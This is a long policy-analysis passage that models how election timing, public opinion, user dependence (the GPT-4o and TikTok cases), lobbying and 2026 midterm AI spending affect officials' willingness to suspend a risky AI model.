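An approaching election gives officials a reason to prevent disasters if voters reward them for doing so. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters do, using returns from more than 3,000 American counties in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They measured how the governing party's vote share within each county changed over time with federal disaster spending there. Spending on relief after a disaster won votes, but spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect.

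Preparedness was nevertheless a better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages for projects the government chose to fund, and additional projects might prevent less damage per dollar. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

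They suggest several reasons why voters might behave this way, and two apply closely to AI. A family that receives a relief cheque knows what it gained, but nobody can observe the flood damage that a levee prevented. A levee may also not be needed until after the president who paid for it has left office. An official who suspends an AI model faces both problems, and the suspension, unlike a levee, immediately takes something away from people.

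Relief may also reduce the political damage a disaster does to an official. Suppose that a vigorous response to an AI disaster, with compensation and visits to the affected hospitals, would win back a quarter of the support the department head would otherwise lose. Her threshold then rises from 30% to 40%, though the disaster is just as bad for everyone else.

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) dispute the view that voters don't care about preparedness. According to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of their work, legislators typically think, wrongly, that the public prefers help after a disaster. People may want preparedness without changing their vote over it, so this finding and the earlier one could both be true. If officials do underestimate their voters, the department head may be waiting to avoid a punishment that would not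 come.

### A threshold that depends on the date

The earlier model assumed that an official pays for a disaster whenever it happens. Suppose instead that she cares only about the next election. Let *q* be the chance that the disaster, if it is going to happen, comes before the vote. Her expected blame for waiting is then *pqb*, and she acts when

*pqb* > *a*, or equivalently *p* > *a*/(*qb*).

With the earlier figures (*a* = 6 and *b* = 20), a *q* of 0.5 raises her threshold from 30% to 60%. Society's threshold stays at 5%, because a disaster does the same damage before or after an election.

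To relate *q* to the calendar, suppose the staff's estimate covers the next two years and the disaster is equally likely to occur in any month of that period.

| Time until the vote | *q* | Lowest risk on which the official acts |
|---|---|---|
| Two years or more | 1 | 30% |
| 18 months | 0.75 | 40% |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 60% |
| About 7 months | 0.3 | 100% |
| 5 weeks | About 0.05 | None; she always waits |

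An official who faces a 50% risk would suspend the model if the election were 18 months away, but not if it were a year away. She would also suspend it the morning after the election, when the next one is years away.

The political damage from acting may also depend on the date. If Nordhaus was right about memory, a suspension that does 6 units of damage on the eve of a vote might do only 2 early in the term. The department head's threshold would then be 10%, so she would have acted on her 15%. An approaching election makes acting more damaging for her and waiting safer, and both effects discourage suspension.

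The loss to society depends on the length of the delay. At a 15% risk, and with the damage set at 100 as before, a five-week wait adds about 0.7 to the expected damage, provided the official acts after the vote. A year's wait adds 7.5, which is more than the loss of 5 from the suspension itself. The loss from waiting could be far larger if the danger is concentrated in that period, for example because the developer plans to publish the model's weights that month.

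A disaster the spring after an election would still damage an official's career, so it is too strong to assume that officials care only about the next vote. If blame after the vote counts half as much as blame before it, the risk at which the official would act a year ahead falls from 60% to 40%. Five weeks ahead, she would act at 57%, whereas under the original assumption she would wait however high the risk was.

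### What a developer could do with the calendar

The bank studies measured what regulators did, not whether banks planned around elections. The claims that follow about AI developers are inferred from the model.

A developer could release a model of doubtful safety about seven months before a national election. By the figures in the table, an official who thinks only of the next vote would then have no reason to suspend it before the election. In the meantime, clinics and small firms would build the model into their work, making a suspension politically harder for her in the new term too. Part of the developer's protection from suspension would therefore be permanent.

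The timing and audience of a disclosure also matter. Suppose the developer discovers that outsiders can get past its safeguards. If it tells the official privately a month before the vote, she will probably wait, and the developer can later say truthfully that it informed the government. Publishing the same facts that month is riskier for the company because voters would know that the official knew. She would face more blame if something went wrong, and a frightened public might reward her for acting. A developer concerned only with keeping its model online would therefore tell the official early and delay telling the public. Rules requiring prompt public reporting of incidents would remove most of this choice.

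An order already in force can also become vulnerable as a vote approaches. Suppose the department head suspended the model early in the term, and that she will lose 6 if it is still offline on election day but only 2 if it is back. Lifting the suspension five weeks before the vote saves her 4. At a 15% risk, the blame she expects from a disaster in those five weeks is only 0.15. A developer that contests the order therefore doesn't need to win in court. It could ask for a hearing in the middle of the campaign, when she least wants the dispute in the news, and offer a modest repair that lets her say the facts have changed. If it expects the opposition to win and to be friendlier, it might prefer to prolong the case until the government changes.

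A rival developer or a campaign group could also use the election calendar to get a model suspended, by holding back a damaging test result until the last weeks before a vote. Some releases will fall just before elections by chance, so the date alone is poor evidence of strategic pressure.

### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

An election can speed up action that voters want. In September 2012, less than two months before the presidential election, Barack Obama filed a complaint against China at the World Trade Organization over subsidies for car parts. He was campaigning that day in Ohio, a swing state. If acting against an AI company is popular, officials will be most eager to do it just before the vote. An AI regulator should therefore expect that, near elections, unpopular restrictions will come too late and popular ones will come too early or on weak evidence.

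Some problems are also too large to put off. During the two banking crises that Liu and Ngo excluded from their raw counts, 705 banks failed in the year before elections and 577 in the year after. They argue that severe failures are harder to delay and that a governor can blame a national crisis on somebody else. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because with full controls they found that bank failures fell before elections in the crisis years too. An AI model that is visibly causing damage would be hard to leave online until after an election, regardless of the polls. Election timing probably matters more when only specialists have seen the warning.

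Officials in their last term have less to lose from either choice. If both losses, *a* and *b*, shrink to a tenth, their ratio is unchanged, so a purely selfish official keeps the same threshold for acting. An official who also weighs the public's losses, as in the earlier calculation about conscience, would act on risks above about 5.5%, compared with 9% when she was seeking re-election. The behavior of the retiring senators in the trade study is consistent with this. But a president in a final term may still care about the party's next candidate, and a departing official may hope to work for the company she regulates.

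Appointing officials protects them from electoral pressure less than one might expect, because they may depend on somebody who faces the voters. State bank regulators in the 1920s were appointed, and they protected the governors who could dismiss them. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised the national banks, was appointed for five years, and the president could remove him only with the Senate's agreement. Election campaigns had no visible effect on his bank closures. Even strong legal protection may not be enough. Müller found only limited evidence that central banks resisted the electoral cycle when setting lending rules, although they do seem to resist it when setting interest rates.

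Developers find it harder to time a release around an election when the date is not fixed. A British prime minister can call an election at any point in a five-year term, so a company that releases a model seven months before the expected date may find that the vote has already taken place. But ministers can also use this flexibility to call the election first and announce the painful decision afterwards. Brown and Dinç found that their result held when they accounted for early elections, so flexible dates do not seem to remove the delay.

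### Timing and AI decisions so far

There have been far too few drastic actions against AI models for a test like Liu and Ngo's, which used nearly two thousand bank failures. The US order of June 2026 came less than five months before the midterm elections, though the simple version of the model would have predicted a delay. But the president was not on the ballot, and the administration may have expected the order to be popular or considered the danger urgent. Congress set the deadline in its TikTok law for January 2025, about eleven weeks after a presidential election, but the owner also needed time to find a buyer.

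More cases would not by themselves show whether elections delay restrictions on AI models. Researchers can recognise a delayed bank closure because the bank's accounts show how weak it was, whatever the regulator decided. AI models have no equivalent of a capital ratio, so when a model stays online until after an election, the regulator may have been cautious or afraid to act, or the model may have had nothing wrong with it. To find out which, researchers would need to know when officials first received a warning and how serious their own staff thought it was.

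## Public opinion, and the people who would lose from a shutdown

The department head in the opening example delays suspending a widely used model because she expects to lose support, but American polls give her little reason to expect this. In a survey of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, and only 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Those who said too fast included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

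Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked more directly about restraint. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Seventy-three percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Respondents also put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

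These results do not depend much on the pollster. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026, and in every one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. The wording does not seem to matter much either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the "too quickly" share at 63%, even though the February 2026 survey let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans also said AI was advancing too quickly.

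American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% of Americans called AI's present effect on society negative, 10% called it positive, and most thought it mixed. A separate Ipsos survey of 32 countries in 2026 found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The governments of Indonesia and Brazil may therefore have less public support for restraining AI than the US government has.

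### What a majority is worth on election day

A poll of this kind measures which side people take (direction). An official also needs to know how strongly they feel (intensity) and how much the issue affects their votes (salience). Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still choose a candidate for her position on taxes.

The polls give some evidence of intensity. Of the 73% in the Quinnipiac survey who worried about human survival, about half were "very concerned" and the rest "somewhat". There is less evidence of salience. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue can't easily express a view on it by voting, however strong that view is.

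Opinion has also been steadier than one might expect. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. In June 2026 it was again 52%, although AI systems had improved greatly in between. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, however, nearly four in ten adults now believe that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

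An official can lose votes by doing what most people say they want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 64 of every 100 voters want AI slowed down, and that one in a hundred of them would switch to the official's party because she suspended a dangerous model. She gains 0.64 votes. Suppose also that ten of the 100 voters rely on the model every day, and that one in ten of them would leave her party over the suspension. She loses 1 vote, for a net loss of 0.36. If the majority cared enough about the issue that one in fifty of them switched to her, she would gain 1.28 votes and come out ahead.

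The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such imbalances last. Suppose a suspension would cost each of 100,000 firms $5,000, and the reduction in risk is worth $20 to each of 60 million adults. The adults would gain $1.2 billion and the firms would lose $500 million, so the suspension is worthwhile. But hardly anyone will spend an afternoon lobbying for a $20 benefit, especially one they would get anyway if others lobbied. A firm that stands to lose $5,000 may well call its representative, and a trade association can lobby for thousands of firms at once.

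The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "client politics" for policies that benefit a small group and place a small burden on each of many people. Leaving a risky model online is a fairly good example, since the developer and its business customers get most of the benefit while everybody shares the risk. Suspending the model places the burden on the developer and its customers and spreads the benefit across the public. Wilson thought policies of that kind usually needed someone to rouse a sympathetic but inattentive public, often with the help of a scandal or an accident.

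A popular chatbot doesn't fit Wilson's scheme neatly, because a very large number of people would also lose something if it were suspended. About one in four American adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and many of them must also think that AI is advancing too quickly. They can consistently hold that view and still object to losing a chatbot they use.

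Support for slower AI development does not establish support for removing a tool that people already use. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans favoured slowing development but opposed stopping it. Both options concern development. The Quinnipiac question on safety standards mentions a drawback, but it is a delay to future systems, which would take nothing away from respondents. None of these questions covers whether people would give up an AI assistant they already use.

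Poll answers can change a good deal when the question includes a price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll about building a data centre in the respondent's area. Support was 37% with no price mentioned, 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and 12% if it would add $50. Those prices were for expanding AI, but support for restraining it might fall in a similar way if the question included a price.

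### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. The removal is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what users do when they lose their model, although it was a company's product decision rather than a government order, and OpenAI offered a newer model in exchange.

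Complaints filled the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts. Some users had lost a working routine, and others felt they had lost a companion. One angry post got 10,000 upvotes. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring back GPT-4o, which then returned as a "legacy" option. He also admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on in their work.

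Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected every English-language post on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read and sorted every post by content. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fell into none of the study's ten categories.

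Lai also asked what turned private disappointment into protest. Most posts did not complain strongly about a loss of choice, and about 15% of these demanded rights or a say in the company's decisions. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% did. The second group is so small that its figure is only suggestive, and Lai treats the link as an association. But a government suspension is more plainly coercive than a product update, so if the pattern is real, officials should expect many people to object to their authority as well as complain about the lost software.

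OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, having announced the retirement on 29 January. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) follows the movement from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, using 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting was highest around the final retirement, well above the first peak, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

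| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | None | About two weeks |
| Position of GPT-4o beforehand | The default model in ChatGPT | An optional older model, which 0.1% of users chose each day, according to OpenAI |
| Activity under the hashtag | A first, smaller peak | The highest of the whole period |
| Result | OpenAI restored the model within days | OpenAI retired the model |

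So the larger protest failed, although the smaller one had succeeded. In the six months between them, most users had time to move to other models, and those who remained were more vocal but far fewer. The notice may also have helped. This might encourage an official somewhat, but she can't offer six months of overlap if the model is dangerous now.

Wu used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, separately, by the reasons users gave and by what they asked for. Among posts with a stated reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model, 31% cited its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts with a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted continued access, and only about 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy. These percentages are rough, and the reliability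 checks so far cover only the reasons, using 200 posts and a single human coder.

Some users were also angry about measures milder than withdrawal. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to interventions of this kind, including safety mechanisms. An official who limits a model instead of suspending it may still face protests from its most devoted users.

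The protesters were a tiny share of the public. Over eight months, fewer than one account posted under the hashtag for every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users, and those accounts posted almost ten times each on average. Many unhappy people will never have posted, so this understates the discontent, but it shows how few people can sustain a visible campaign. A minister's office that receives thousands of messages cannot easily tell whether they represent millions of voters or a few hundred, and AI-written messages will make this harder.

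Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, draws the most direct conclusion about government. He argues that once users are attached to a model, later safety changes become politically or commercially harder to make, so regulators have less time to act effectively. He examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours, most of them from X, and found emotional attachment in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. The argument is plausible, but he did not test it. Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts whether they would accept regulation, and 150 posts from people upset enough to write within two days can't show how the Japanese or American public would react to a government order.

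Users may also misjudge what they are defending. Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two later models in 14 scripted conversations about distress and companionship, using an automated judge to score 2,100 replies. The models' empathy scores did not differ significantly. The newest model, GPT-5-mini, was better at recognising a crisis, averaging 9.2 out of 10 against GPT-4o's 8.4, but also somewhat more likely to give advice best left to professionals. In a conversation about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

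An automated judge may miss something users felt, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o for most subscribers. Still, the result resembles Healy and Malhotra's finding about levees. Users notice immediately when a model's manner changes, but few will ever see a case in which a safer model caught a crisis.

### TikTok: a ban that took effect and went unenforced

OpenAI had no reason to encourage the anger over GPT-4o, because the anger was aimed at OpenAI. If a government suspends a model, the developer and its users both want it restored, and the developer can reach all of them through the product. The American law against TikTok is the best-known case of this kind. TikTok is a video app with about 170 million American users, and its owner was the Chinese company ByteDance. Many members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data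 on Americans or to influence what they watched.

On 7 March 2024, TikTok showed its users a message urging them to call Congress to stop a shutdown, and helped them find their representative's number. Callers, some of them children, flooded congressional offices. A House committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to none, and six days later the full House passed it by 352 to 65. This first appeal may even have backfired, because several members took the calls as proof of the influence they were worried about.

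President Biden signed the final version on 24 April 2024. It gave ByteDance 270 days to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance did not sell in time, the law would bar app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each user. Legislators could vote for this at little risk because nobody would lose the app before the November election, many members expected a sale, and another branch of government would have to enforce the ban.

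Public support for banning TikTok fell as the ban came closer, from 50% of Americans in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, according to Pew's surveys. Opponents were not a majority either, because many people were unsure. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, joined the app during the 2024 campaign and promised to save it. After he won, he said he had a warm spot for TikTok and gave it some of the credit for his support among young voters.

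The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and the ban took effect on 19 January, the last full day of Biden's term. Biden's officials had said they would leave enforcement to the next administration. TikTok wanted firmer assurances for the companies that hosted and distributed it, and went offline on the evening of 18 January. The White House called this a stunt. TikTok told users in a message on the app that a law had banned it and that Trump had indicated he would work on a solution. The next day, Trump promised an order to delay enforcement. TikTok returned after roughly half a day and thanked him by name.

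In the earlier model's terms, the message lowered *a*, the political cost of acting, for an official who wanted to lift the ban, and probably made it negative. Millions of people had just lost the app, and the company had told them which politician could bring it back. This gave the incoming president an unusually good opportunity to please a large audience on his first day.

Trump signed an order on 20 January that suspended enforcement for 75 days. He extended the delay in April, June and September, and later in September he approved the outline of a sale and allowed another 120 days. The statute permitted only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced, so most of the delay had no clear legal basis. A new joint venture with mostly American investors took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, a year after the deadline. ByteDance kept just under 20%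 of the venture.

The users' influence on this is hard to isolate because Trump also wanted a deal with China and may have thought a sale under American control was better policy than a shutdown. The law did eventually lead to a change of ownership, so the company and its users delayed and softened the outcome but didn't defeat it. Still, Congress had passed the ban by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it without dissent, yet for a year no official was willing to take the app away from its users.

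An AI suspension would in some ways be harder for an official than the TikTok ban. TikTok's users had nine months' warning and could watch videos elsewhere, whereas the department head would cut off a clinic's scheduling software overnight. But a model that could help attackers shut down the power grid is a more concrete danger than possible foreign influence, and an official who can describe that danger may get more patience from the public.

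### How dependence raises the cost of acting

Organisations that can't function without an AI product have more to lose from a shutdown than people who merely enjoy it, even if those people are numerous and loud. If a clinic's AI scheduling tool is suspended in the first weeks of use, the staff still remember the old system and face only an irritating week. A year later, the clinic may have cancelled the old software and left two administrative posts unfilled, so a suspension would mean cancelled appointments.

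AI use at work is growing quickly. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who used AI every day in their jobs rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% in November, and the share who never used it at work fell from 58% to 45%. Daily use is an imperfect measure of dependence, because many of these people could switch to a rival model within an hour. Suspending one model would hurt them much less than suspending several models with the same fault.

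Such growth could raise the department head's threshold for acting. In the earlier example, acting would do her 6 units of political damage. Suppose 2 of those units come from the developer and its investors, and 4 from people who would lose the tool. If the number of people who depend on it grows by half, roughly as daily use at work did in those seven months, the 4 units become 6 and the total becomes 8. Her threshold then rises from 30% to 40%.

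Part of this increase is reasonable, because a suspension harms society more when more people depend on the model. *S* might rise from 5 to 7.5. If the damage from a disaster, *D*, stayed at 100, society's threshold would rise from 5% to 7.5%. But a model that more hospitals and power companies use can probably also do more damage. If *D* also grows by half, society's threshold stays at 5%. The official's blame for inaction does not grow with *D*, so wider use can make her more reluctant to act even when the case for acting is as good as before.

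A shutdown is also harder when the government itself depends on the model. If a benefits office uses it to process claims, the department head's opponents will include cabinet colleagues, who can reach her more easily than any trade association can. She may also need the model herself. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to American federal agencies for a dollar. This was an ordinary way to win a customer, and there is no evidence that either company had suspensions in mind, but a suspension would be more disruptive if agencies came to rely on the assistants.

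A developer that wanted protection from suspension could seek out this kind of customer, for example by offering discounts to emergency services or making it hard to move records to a competitor. This would be almost impossible to distinguish from good salesmanship. Backup systems would weaken the protection.

The people who depend most on a model may also be the most likely to defend it. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that people who used AI most often had highly positive opinions of it but were a relatively small group. Since then, more people have become frequent users, yet overall opinion has worsened. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported both rising use and worsening views.

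### The people who lose from AI

People who would lose from a shutdown have a lot at stake, but AI also imposes concentrated losses on people who can organise against it. A driver who expects a self-driving lorry to take his job has far more than $20 at stake in AI policy, as does a family whose electricity bill rises after a data centre opens nearby. Olson's argument applies to these people as much as to the developer's customers, and they may outnumber those customers.

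Their worries are widespread. Nearly eight in ten Americans in the Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expected it to increase them. In the Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Complaints tied to a particular place tend to become election issues. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major races before the 2026 midterm elections, in which AI companies and their critics both spent money.

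Public distrust also makes it harder for developers to argue their own case. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Users may fight for a product without trusting its maker, as they did in the GPT-4o protest, but people who don't use it have little reason to take the company's side. If an official could win the support of the unions and the data-centre campaigners, and this reduced the political damage she would suffer by acting from 6 to 2, she would act on any risk above 10%. The department head would then suspend the model, because her staff put the risk at 15%.

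Whether these groups would help her depends on the measure she chooses. Suspending a model because it can plan attacks on power grids would not lower electricity bills, and it would save few jobs if employers switched to a competitor. A limit on training new models would suit these groups much better, because it would reduce demand for data centres and might delay the automation that workers fear, without taking away existing software. It is also closer to what people ask for when they tell pollsters that AI should slow down. The public support in the polls is probably real for that kind of limit, but much less dependable for an order that switches off a model people are using.

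An accident could change this quickly. If a model caused a blackout, many people who had never thought about AI policy would have a reason to vote on it, and the official would face more blame for leaving the model online than for taking it down. But the damage, which an earlier suspension might have prevented, would already have happened.

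## Pressure from developers

A developer can pressure an official without waiting for its users to complain. Most of what developers do to influence governments is ordinary lobbying, which is lawful and often useful. If the department head is about to suspend a model, for example, she should know which clinics rely on it.

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The count includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and many of the clients were hospitals, banks and media companies that use AI rather than build it. Companies and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring, and unions, universities and charities did the rest. Even if every lobbyist is honest, an official who listens to them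 all will learn more about the harm a shutdown would do than about the risk of doing without one. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbying has held back federal regulation, but their figures can't establish this, since companies also hire more lobbyists when they expect new laws.

Some actions by developers change one of the quantities in the model: the political damage from acting (*a*), the blame for inaction (*b*) or the official's estimate of the risk (*p*).

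### Campaign money and threats to leave

Campaign money directly raises *a* for elected politicians. It can also raise *a* for appointed officials, because politicians can dismiss them or take away their powers. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that the governor signed in December 2025. When he ran for Congress, a pro-industry network called Leading the Future mounted an $8 million campaign against him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Other legislators could see that he had been targeted after sponsoring such a law.

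This kind of spending is legal in the United States. An explicit offer of money in return for a vote would be a bribe, but a group may announce in general terms whom it intends to help. The leaders of Leading the Future did so in a statement to the news site NOTUS, promising to support "candidates who grasp the stakes".

Developers can also threaten to take jobs or services elsewhere. In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The Act passed the following year with obligations for general-purpose models. Altman may have been raising a real technical difficulty, which is ordinary advocacy and something legislators would need to hear. But his quick reversal suggests that OpenAI was never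 close to leaving.

A threat can work even if the official doubts it. Suppose a developer says it will build a planned data centre abroad if the department head suspends its model. Losing the data centre would do her 6 units of political damage, and she thinks there is a one-in-three chance the company means it. The threat therefore adds 2 to *a*, which raises her threshold for acting from 30% to 40%. Some of the lost investment is also a loss to society, so she should take that part into account. But if the company would only move the project to another part of the country, most of the loss would fall on local politicians and very little on the country as a whole.

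### The China argument

Developers and their investors often argue that restraint at home would help China. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the industry's argument that 50 different sets of state AI laws would slow American companies and give China an edge. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google, promises to strengthen national security "in the AI race against China", according to Tanglis and O'Grady.

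This argument raises *a*, because opponents can accuse an official who suspends an American model of helping a rival power. It also lowers *b*, because if a disaster follows, she can say that the country could not risk falling behind, or that a Chinese model would have done the same damage a few months later. If *a* rises from 6 to 7 and *b* falls from 20 to 14, her threshold rises from 30% to 50%.

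It is lawful for developers to argue that restrictions would help foreign rivals, and they may be right. If a ban on training moved dangerous research to a country with weaker safeguards, it would reduce risk less than its supporters hoped, and it might also give up a military advantage. The argument is much weaker against a three-week suspension while a developer repairs one model's safeguards. Leaving a model online is also a security risk if it helps plan attacks on power grids, because foreign intelligence services could use it too. Officials need to know how many months of delay a particular measure would cause and what a rival could do in that time, and a lobbyist who makes the same argument against every measure doesn't give them that information.

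### Control over test results and incident reports

Developers run most of the tests on their own models and usually learn of failures first. They can therefore keep an official's estimate of *p* low just by withholding what they find.

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of employees' discussions about its technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Nobody has shown that the executives broke a law or were trying to influence an oversight decision, so this is evidence of control over information, not of strategic pressure. Still, for more than a year, officials judging how well AI companies protected their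 secrets did not know about the breach.

An official can learn something from a developer's silence if she knows which tests it has run. Suppose half of all models like the one she is assessing would fail a certain test. Failing implies a 27% risk of disaster and passing implies a 3% risk, so she puts the risk at 15% before seeing a result. A developer whose model passed will show her the result. If she knows the developer ran the test but it doesn't show her the result, she should infer that the model failed and raise her estimate to 27%. But if half of all developers never run the test and she doesn't know whether this one did, there may be no result to show, and her estimate should rise only to 19%. If her threshold for acting is 25%, she would act in the first case and wait in the second.

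A rule that made developers list every test they run, even without the scores, would therefore reduce their control over *p*. Some campaigners want wider disclosure. Public First Action wants companies that make advanced AI to tell lawmakers and other authorities in advance what they are doing, and it wants legal protection for whistleblowers (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Companies have good reasons to keep some results, such as instructions for an attack, from the public, but those reasons seldom apply to an official with a security clearance.

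### Who paid for the 2026 midterm campaigns

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are the main test so far of how AI money can influence politics. Most of this money went through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, but may not give candidates money or coordinate the spending with their campaigns. Political spending by companies and very rich individuals has grown since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010. Super PACs have to name their donors, but a nonprofit can give to one without naming its own donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the election.

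Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Meta has its own super PACs. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta put $45 million into one of them to fight state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two more.

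A rival network, Public First, wants binding rules for the leading AI developers, including its best-known backer, Anthropic. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Gage. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gifts on elections, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. In one reporting period, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money may have come from other donors, but a restricted gift can free unrestricted money for campaigns.

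A developer may also support regulation for strategic reasons, because rules can hurt its competitors more than they hurt it. Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending, told NPR that the hostility between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic's donations are consistent with this motive, but also with a sincere belief that advanced AI needs stronger rules.

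Two smaller groups on the same side depended less on developers. Guardrails Alliance drew support from AI workers and teachers' unions, and former Democratic campaign staff helped lead Tomorrow Together.

Super PACs that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million on candidates through 6 November, while the industry's spent $27.9 million, according to Gage's figures. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that White's own tracker puts the combined total slightly higher, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. These totals cover only reported spending for or against federal candidates, so they leave out issue advertising and state races. They also don't measure how much money was available. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced raising more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape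 as cash piles up* (2026).

Many reports of the election combine the AI industry's money with the much larger sums from cryptocurrency companies. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts $250 million from the two industries together, of which $170 million came from crypto. The two are hard to separate completely. Duong, who studies campaign spending by the finance and technology industries, points out that the main crypto and AI networks both took large donations from Andreessen Horowitz and its executives, and spent on some of the same races.

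### How the candidates fared

The largest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June, where Bores was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give the industry's network an opponent of regulation. It is also unclear whether the network caused the defeat, since Bores's supporters had outspent it by nearly two to one.

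Both networks did well in other primaries. A CNBC analysis from July, reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, found that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had already won and one had lost. Every candidate backed by Public First except Bores had also won.

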